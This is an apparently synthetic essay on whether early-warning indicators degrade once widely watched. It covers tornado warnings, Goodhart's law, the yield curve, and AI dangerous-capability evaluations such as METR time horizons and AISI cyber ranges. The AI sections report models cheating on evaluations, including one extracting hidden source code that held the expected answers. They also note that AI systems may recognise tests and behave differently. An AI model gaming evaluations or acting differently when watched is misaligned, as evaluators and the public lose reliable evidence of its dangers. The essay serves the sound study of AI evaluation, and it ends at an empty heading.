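# Do early-warning indicators lose their predictive power once widely watched, and would signals of dangerous AI capabilities do the same?

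## What an early-warning indicator is and how its reliability is measured

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that people watch because it tends to change before an event of interest. Economists watch the yield curve, which compares long-term with short-term interest rates, for signs of a recession. Nurses watch a patient's pulse and breathing. AI companies and some government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a defended computer network. An indicator gets its reputation from its record of successes and false alarms, which often comes partly from years when few people were watching it. Once it is widely watched, investors may trade on the signal, governments may try to prevent the event, and organisations may learn which of their numbers outsiders care about. Whether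 the indicator still works after that is mostly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "works" means.

Tornado warnings in the United States are a familiar case with a long record. A local office of the National Weather Service issues a warning when it has enough evidence that a tornado is coming. Some warnings are followed by a tornado, some are false alarms, and some tornadoes arrive without a warning. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines 31 years of these warnings. Forecasters gave advance warning of about 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. Advance warnings came 18.8 minutes ahead on average, with no trend over those 26 years.

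### The measures

A yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes: an alarm followed by the event (a hit), an event without an alarm (a miss), an alarm without an event (a false alarm), or neither. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains the standard measures with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. It rained on 105 of the 365 days, so the base rate, which is how often the event happens with or without an alarm, was 29%. The forecasters predicted rain on 82 of those 105 days, so the hit rate, which is the share of events that the indicator signalled in advance, was 78%. They also predicted rain on 38 of the 260 dry days, so the false-alarm rate, which is the share of quiet periods in which the indicator signalled an event, was 15%. Those 38 mistakes were among 120 rain forecasts, so the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that no event followed,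 was 32%.

False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio are easy to confuse, and here one is twice the other. Specialists have had trouble with them too. In 2009 *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *Corrigendum* (2009) titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?" Calculating the false-alarm rate also requires a count of quiet periods, which can be hard to get because nobody records every occasion when a tornado could have formed but didn't. Brooks and Correia assumed that tornadoes made up a tenth of the situations in which forecasters considered a warning. They call the figure arbitrary but find that it does not change the pattern of their results.

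Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event. Average lead time depends on how missed and late warnings are counted. Until October 2007 the weather service entered a lead time of zero for every tornado it had not warned of in advance. The official average therefore rose whenever forecasters caught more tornadoes, even if their advance warnings came no earlier than before. Brooks and Correia found that this explains all of the long-term rise in the first half of their record. The service now divides each tornado into one-minute segments and averages over those, so a warning issued after touchdown can still have a positive lead time. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2022 tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth area that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes.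 The warning went out seven minutes after it touched down, and the official lead time was 2.65 minutes.

### A worked example

If 120 events occur over 1,000 months, an indicator with a 90% hit rate signals 108 of them and misses 12. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it also raises 88 alarms in the 880 quiet months. Of its 196 alarms, 108, or 55%, come before an event. Almost half of the alarms are false, despite the high hit rate and low false-alarm rate, because quiet months are so common.

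| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | All alarms | Share followed by an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 120 | 108 | 88 | 196 | 55% |
| 70% | 20% | 120 | 84 | 176 | 260 | 32% |
| 90% | 10% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 116 | 16% |
| 96% | 20% | 120 | 115 | 176 | 291 | 40% |
| 82% | 5% | 120 | 98 | 44 | 142 | 69% |

If the indicator's hit rate falls to 70% and its false-alarm rate rises to 20%, it signals 84 events and raises 176 false alarms, and the share of alarms that an event follows drops to 32%. The share also drops when events are rarer, even if the indicator's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If only 20 events occur in the 1,000 months, the original 90% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate produce 18 hits and 98 false alarms, and an event follows 16% of alarms.

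With hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms followed by an event is hb / (hb + f(1 − b)). Equivalently, an alarm multiplies the odds of an event by h/f. For the first indicator that factor is 9, which raises the odds from 120 to 880 (about 0.14 to 1) to about 1.23 to 1, or 55%. For the worse indicator the factor is 3.5. A rising false-alarm ratio alone cannot show that an indicator has deteriorated, because the ratio also rises when h/f stays the same and the event becomes less frequent.

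The percentage of correct calls is a poor measure of reliability here because, as CAWCR warns, the most common outcome dominates it. In the example, a device that never raised an alarm would be right in 88% of months. The good indicator is right in 90%. The worse one is right in 79%, less often than the device that never raises an alarm, although its alarms still carry real information. Reliability is also harder to measure with few events. The example has a generous 120, but with only ten, hit rates of 90% and 70% would differ by two events, which could easily be due to luck.

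### The alarm level

Most indicators give a reading on a scale, and someone has to choose the alarm level, the reading that counts as an alarm and requires a response. Readings before events tend to be higher than readings in quiet periods, but the two sets overlap, so no alarm level separates them cleanly. A lower alarm level catches more events but also produces more false alarms. Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory, which measures an indicator's quality by the distance between the two sets of readings and treats the alarm level as a separate choice.

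The last two rows of the table show the effect of changing only the alarm level for the indicator with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, assuming that both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the level increases the hit rate to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, while raising it reduces them to 82% and 5%. The false-alarm ratio is 60% at the lower level and 31% at the higher one, even though the indicator's predictive power is the same. This suggests a rough test for any record that has changed. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate moved in the same direction, someone may have moved the alarm level. If the hit rate fell while the false-alarm rate rose, as between the first two rows, a new alarm level cannot explain the change, and the indicator has lost predictive power.

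American tornado warnings went through such a change. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, reported for fiscal year 2005 that it was missing its target for the false-alarm ratio because catching more tornadoes meant raising more false alarms. Surveys of emergency managers and the media had found the extra false alarms "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and greater accuracy. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, above all the one in Joplin, Missouri, there were calls for fewer false alarms. From 2012 the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell, settling near 50%, and the average lead time for those tornadoes dropped to 15.6 minutes. False alarms also fell, and measures of overall skill stayed about the same.

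Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning. They infer this from the pattern of the numbers, though the service also cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30. But the tornadoes themselves were much the same before and after, and warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had attracted no similar complaints, hardly changed in 2012. Brooks and Correia estimate that when the false-alarm ratio is around 75%, as it was before the change, lowering it by one percentage point lowers the hit rate by about two. Bewley and colleagues find a consistent pattern in the service's performance against its official targets, which are a hit rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%. Over the 12 years from fiscal 2011, the service met the false-alarm target nine times and repeatedly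 missed the other two.

### Published, followed and acted on

A "widely watched" indicator may be one that is published, one that people follow, or one that they act on. Publication alone lets the organisation being monitored learn what outsiders measure and what level raises the alarm. People follow an indicator when they adjust their expectations to its readings, and they act on it when they do something they would not otherwise have done, such as selling shares, cutting interest rates or taking shelter.

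Evidence about one of these stages is poor evidence about the others. The weather service can state to the minute when it published each warning, but Bewley and colleagues found that it had no data on how the public responds. Tornado warnings are also unusual because nobody's response affects the tornado. Even if every household in the county took shelter, the hit rate would stay the same. By contrast, a central bank that believes a recession warning may cut interest rates and prevent the recession. The damage that attention can do to an indicator's record depends heavily on whether the people watching it can affect the event.

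An indicator's predictive power is also distinct from its usefulness. Predictive power is how far an alarm shifts the odds of the event, and usefulness is whether anyone makes a better decision because of the alarm. Meteorologists similarly distinguish a forecast's quality from its value. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is excellent but helps nobody. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most measures, yet may still be useful to a forecaster. At airports, where unexpected fog is costly, deliberately forecasting fog too often can be justified.

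If a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the event exceeds 20%. In the example above, the fall from 55% to 32% is a serious loss of predictive power, but it doesn't change the right response to an alarm. At 16%, the precaution is no longer worth taking. The loss of lead time in tornado warnings after 2011 may have reduced their usefulness less than it worsened their record. Brooks and Correia cite earlier work by Simmons and Sutter in which longer lead times were associated with fewer deaths up to about 15 minutes and made little or no difference beyond that. But Brooks and Correia call the effect on the public unclear, and these figures don't cover tornadoes that no longer got any advance warning. A warning can also lead people to prevent the event, in which case the record shows a false alarm.

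### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the 1970s two economists gave reasons to expect that a statistical relation will change when people start to use it. One was Charles Goodhart, who spoke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to guide policy by the money supply, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, covers the British case, which began with a new system of monetary management in 1971. Goodhart's law is that any pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line based on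 limited observation, and grants that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is better known and much stronger, because it drops the word "tend". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns relations that were real but depended on the institutions of their time, rather than flukes.

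Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) explained why relations estimated under one policy can fail under another, an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Statistical models of an economy summarise people's decisions. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on the policy in force, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers see their own price at once but the general price level only imperfectly, so unexpected inflation looks to each of them like stronger demand for their own goods, and they produce more. As long as average inflation stays steady, the data will show a stable relation between rising prices and rising output. But a government that tries to exploit this relation with permanently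 higher inflation gains no extra output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate. Lucas wrote that the critique is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, since forecasters keep adjusting their models as errors come in.

Goodhart had in mind relations that fail under pressure for the sake of control, and Lucas had in mind relations that fail when policy changes. Neither claimed that a relation fails just because people look at it, so their arguments don't cover an indicator that many people follow but nobody uses for control or policy. Neither argument implies that the failure is total or irreparable, either. Lucas thought that economists might be able to forecast the response to a policy change if the public had discussed and understood the new rule. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows, in a model, that a statistician who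 knows how hard it is for people to doctor their data can work out how much doctoring a prediction formula will provoke, and adjust the formula until it predicts as well as it did on honest data. It is a strong assumption that the statistician knows this, and Hennessy and Goodhart note that some of the bias remains in related work by Frankel and Kartik, where people differ from one another.

### How a watched signal can weaken

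Several different processes are called Goodhart's law, though some have little to do with it. An indicator may never have had much predictive power, because researchers tried many candidates and kept the one that best fitted past data, and that fit was partly chance. If the indicator forecasts prices, traders who act on it can move those prices until little remains to forecast. If people can prevent or cause the event, their response to the alarm changes the outcome. A firm that outsiders judge by a number may find ways to influence the measurement without changing the underlying danger. Unlike a thermometer or a bond market, an AI system being evaluated may recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Whoever sets the alarm level can also move it, as the weather service appears to have done in 2012, which changes the indicator's record without changing its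 predictive power.

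## The warning signals used for AI and their record so far

Judging whether attention weakens an AI warning signal requires knowing how well the signal worked to begin with. Most of these signals have a short record because they date from 2024 or later, and the organisations that publish them have already changed the tests several times.

### Tests of specific dangers

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the closest thing AI has to an ordinary alarm. AI companies run them, as do outside bodies the companies give access to. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) calls the company's tests "early warning evaluations" because they are meant to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, before it gets there. OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems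 without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gives this rating to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in two ways. Its "narrow" suite consists of separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model starts with a foothold and has to carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI acknowledged in mid-2026 that its ranges until then had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so success on them was weaker evidence of hacking ability than success against a well-defended company would be.

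### Measures of general progress

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of task it can finish. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model therefore has a one-half chance of completing a task that takes a person time h.

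GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the model worked alone. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance at each one.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Estimates for single models are much less certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR first reported about 14.5 hours for that model, then lowered the figure to about 12 after a statistical correction in March.

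In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress is still exponential on some tasks, mainly those a computer can mark, but results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

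The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point rise in just over two months was about twice the usual pace. But Epoch also gave six models, including the top two on the index, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

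### Forecasters and company insiders

Expert forecasts are another warning signal. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and proven forecasters what AI will be able to do in six months, one year and five years. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks such a panel may be the most flexible forecasting tool available, because its organisers can later check who was right. Longer-range surveys are harder to check and less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before.

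Other signals exist only inside AI companies. Chief executives often quote the share of code that AI writes. Cotra would rather know the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed with little human involvement, because that shows how much authority the company has handed over to AI. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's unusually close review of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's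 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The same figures led to a disagreement about whether AI had already crossed a warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this claim was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

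### Why nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate

Scoring these signals as meteorologists score tornado warnings would require definitions roughly like these:

| Signal | Hit | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation or cyber range | A model passes the test and can do the same in the real world | A model passes but fails against real targets | A model fails the test but can do it in the real world |
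| Time horizon or Epoch index | The measure speeds up before a capability jump | The measure speeds up and no jump follows | A jump comes without any earlier change in the measure |
| Expert panel | Most experts expect a jump by a certain date, and it happens | They expect it, and it doesn't happen | It happens, and few expected it |
| Share of code changes written and reviewed by AI | The share rises before a company's progress speeds up | The share rises and progress doesn't speed up | Progress speeds up while the share stays flat |

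Nobody appears to have kept such a tally. Expert forecasting is furthest along, since some forecasts have reached their deadlines. Cotra, for one, came third among forecasters who had predicted how AI capabilities would advance during 2025. Even so, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to show how far to trust its methods. (Language models drafted most of their report, which human researchers checked and revised.)

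Estimating a false-alarm rate also requires many quiet periods, and AI has had few. Suppose a signal stayed silent through eight quiet quarters, which is most of the time these measures have existed. Its true false-alarm rate could still be 31% per quarter, because a signal with that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of staying silent through all eight. By the same standard, a signal that correctly warned of two out of two jumps could have a true hit rate as low as 22%.

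There is also no agreement on which event the signals should predict. It could be a model's ability to break into a hardened network, its release to the public, or an attack that causes serious damage. If a model passed a test but caused no damage because its developer restricted access, the warning would count as a hit if the event is the ability and a false alarm if it is the attack. The trend measures have no agreed alarm level either. Sarma and colleagues suggest some, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

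The tests also keep changing. METR has revised its task suite twice since March 2025, and AISI keeps building harder ranges. METR doesn't measure every model, and its August 2026 list had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Even completed tests sometimes give no clear result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A month later, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

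### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported a capability jump on its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. The range is a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

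The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, so the gap between it and the Astra models is hard to dismiss.

Earlier trend estimates correctly predicted growth in AI hacking ability but underestimated its speed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last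 Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The next warnings concerned Astra itself. By 8 August OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. The release began on 3 September, at least 26 days later. By 6 September the security firm Irregular had published an outside test, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports a sharp increase in hacking ability but no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets".

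If the event was a model gaining the ability to break into a hardened network, OpenAI's announcement was correct but gave no lead time, because the model already existed. It did give outsiders a few weeks' notice of the release. AISI's remarks in May came earlier, but they gave no date and didn't say what models would be able to do next. Irregular's result looks like a miss, unless its hardened targets were harder than Zero Energy. Some of Irregular's other tests also made the two generations look similar. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%, whereas on Zero Energy Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did.

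### Can anyone foresee a jump?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Some newer work makes progress look smoother. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Performance rose steadily as the researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use, and they saw no plateau. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but METR still judged it roughly on trend.

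AISI, however, nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and the next two leading models outpaced the new estimate too. The February figure doesn't appear to depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI warns that its curve describes past results and is not a forecast.

Part of the disagreement comes from what people count. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of success at each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete 3% of attacks. At 95% it will complete 19%, and at 98% it will complete 52%. Someone who tracks single steps will see steady improvement, while someone who tracks completed attacks will see the model go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often than not. Real models can retry a failed step,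 so these numbers are only an illustration, but smooth progress on single steps could produce a jump on a range in this way, and counting partial progress might give earlier warning.

The choice of scale can also create a jump. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. The difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a steadily improving model's time horizon will grow several times over in that range for a small gain in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models of 2026 are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so this effect can't explain their recent gains.

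Progress itself can also speed up. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If AI is speeding up AI research, extrapolating from past results will tend to underestimate future ones. The evidence so far suggests that trend lines predict the direction of progress fairly well and its pace roughly. They are a poor guide to when a model will first do a particular dangerous thing. AISI, for example, misjudged how long Zero Energy would last despite having better data than almost anyone.

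### When a test reaches its ceiling

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It has 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

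In the standard logistic model of test results, how much a question reveals about an AI model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of answering correctly. This is highest at 0.25, when p is one half. At GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%, it is about 0.023, less than a tenth of the maximum, and even a much better model could gain at most 2.4 points. The test was not very informative at 5% either, where the figure is 0.048. It was most informative about the best models at some point in the 14 months between those scores, and it can still show whether weaker models are catching up.

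The measures that people watch for danger have the same problem. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, and by May it warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

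AISI keeps its suite usable by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but it also means they understate what models can do. That is reasonable for tracking a trend but a problem for a warning signal, since an attacker can use as many tokens as they can afford. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

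A new test can restore some of the lost information. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer problems may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training. Either way, the rebuilt test can still distinguish better models from worse ones. But replacing tests is slow compared with how fast models outgrow them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and AISI took several hundred times longer to build Zero Energy than GPT-6.2 Astra took to solve it.

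### How gaps in testing turn into missed warnings

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically what happens when tests run out. It places dangers on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples. The newest AI system has a true level of danger, y, that nobody can observe directly. A test can detect what the system can do only if it tests for a danger at or below y, and it may still miss it. Evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate of y, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

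How good the tests are can vary along the scale. Bova and colleagues call this the test sensitivity, r(u), which is the rate at which tests around level u detect danger. If the alarm level is a, the chance that the tests raise the alarm is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from a to y.

Only tests between the alarm level and the system's true level can help, and the chance that they do depends on their combined sensitivity. If sensitivity is constant at a rate k, the estimate is about 1/k below the true level.

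Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. Rates of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weaker ones reproduce their results. The table gives the chance that the tests haven't triggered an alarm by the time AI reaches level 10.

| Testing | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level, alarm level at 5 | Almost 0% | Just under 10% |
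| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, alarm level at 5 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Same drop, alarm level well above 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Even weak tests usually detect the crossing eventually if they cover the whole scale, because each improvement in AI gives them another chance. They detect it about 1.5 units of progress after the crossing, compared with 0.5 for strong tests. In the last row, the strong tests do no better than the weak ones because all of their strength lies below the alarm level. The METR and AISI tests were at risk of a similar problem in spring 2026, when they had many tasks that the best models could already do and few longer ones.

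If evaluators tested only for the worst dangers, they would badly underestimate AI systems until shortly before the alarm was due, or until after it, and would have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

The formula also implies that a big capability jump is easier to detect than a small one, as long as sensitive tests exist at the level it reaches. With the weak tests, a system half a unit above the alarm level has a 22% chance of setting off the alarm, and a system four units above it has an 86% chance. But after a big jump, the system is already far past the point at which people wanted a warning.

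These figures are all illustrative, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests in this way. Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never give false alarms, so their model can show how warnings come late or not at all, but not how often they would be false. They do consider that a developer facing a tight deadline might dismiss a correct first warning as a false positive and then run new tests to justify the dismissal.

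## The yield curve, a recession signal watched since the 1980s

AI's warning signals are too new to show how years of attention affect a signal, but the yield curve has a longer record. Economists publicised it as a recession signal in the late 1980s. The United States had four recessions in the two decades before that and has had four since, so the signal can be compared before and after it became famous.

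### Why the curve inverts

A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying the bond at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays. The yield curve is the set of yields on government bonds that run for different lengths of time. Forecasters usually summarize it with the spread, the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds minus the yield on three-month Treasury bills. Investors normally want a higher yield for tying up their money longer, so the spread is normally positive. When short-term yields rise above long-term yields, the spread turns negative and the curve is inverted.

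There are several explanations of why recessions tend to follow inversions. A ten-year yield mostly reflects the short-term rates that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for the risk of holding a long bond. Central banks usually cut short-term rates in a recession, so investors who expect one will accept a lower long-term yield. On this account, an inversion reflects the forecasts of investors who have a lot of money at stake. Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, put more weight on the central bank. When it raises short-term rates to slow inflation, it often pushes them above long-term rates, and the increase affects the economy a few quarters later. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, describes a third possibility. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so the spread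 is roughly their profit margin, and when it disappears they have less reason to lend.

The signal would fail for different reasons under each explanation. If an inversion reflects investors' forecasts, it will fail when they are wrong, or when they expect rates to fall for some reason other than a recession. If it works through expensive credit, it will fail when households and firms don't need to borrow much.

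### Eight recessions out of eight

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, linked the yield curve to economic growth in his doctoral dissertation in the 1980s. In Bloomberg's *Pioneering Yield-Curve Economist Sees US Able to Dodge Recession* (2023), he said that his indicator was "8 for 8 in forecasting recessions since 1968", with no false alarms. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions, places the economic peaks before those eight in December 1969, November 1973, January 1980, July 1981, July 1990, March 2001, December 2007 and February 2020.

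The signal's lead time has ranged from six to 23 months, according to Harvey's figures as reported by Ma in *The tail wags the dog* (2024). The longest was before the 2007–09 recession. Harvey put the average for the last four recessions at 13 months in Research Affiliates' *The Fed's Wait, Wait, Wait, Then Drip, Drip, Drip Strategy* (2024).

The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* also reports that inversions came before all eight recessions, but it lists three false alarms, more than Harvey does. The curve inverted in late 1966, went almost flat in late 1998, and was inverted again between late 2022 and late 2024, each time without a recession. Harvey's count leaves out the first because it starts in 1968, and the second because he counts an alarm only if the curve stays inverted for a full quarter.

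| What counts | Hits | False alarms before 2022 | False-alarm ratio including 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's rule, from 1968 | 8 | 0 | 11% |
| The same, plus the 1966 inversion | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| The same, plus the flat curve of 1998 | 8 | 2 | 27% |

Eight successes out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem. An indicator with a true hit rate of only 69% would catch eight recessions in a row about one time in twenty, so the record is compatible with a hit rate that low (the one-sided 95% bound). By the same arithmetic, even Harvey's count of eight correct alarms in a row was compatible with 31% of the indicator's alarms being false in the long run.

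One of the eight is also doubtful. The curve inverted in May 2019, nine months before the peak, but the recession came from a pandemic that bond investors could hardly have foreseen. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, a note from the Boston Fed, finds that an inversion probably overstates the risk of recession when interest rates are low relative to what the economy needs, as they were in 2019. Without the 2020 recession, the record is seven out of seven and the lower bound falls to 65%.

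Still, the record is far better than luck. By NBER's dates, the expansions that ended in these eight recessions lasted 625 months in total, and 173 of those months were within 23 months of the next recession. An alarm in a random month of these expansions would have had a 28% chance of falling in that window. The chance of eight random alarms all doing so is about 1 in 29,000.

Four of the five inversions before the late 1980s were followed by recessions, as were four of the five since. The exceptions are the inversions of 1966 and, so far, 2022. But five inversions are too few to rule out a serious decline in predictive power. Even if the true false-alarm ratio had risen to 40%, a group of five would contain at most one false alarm about a third of the time.

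### A published signal that forecasters ignored

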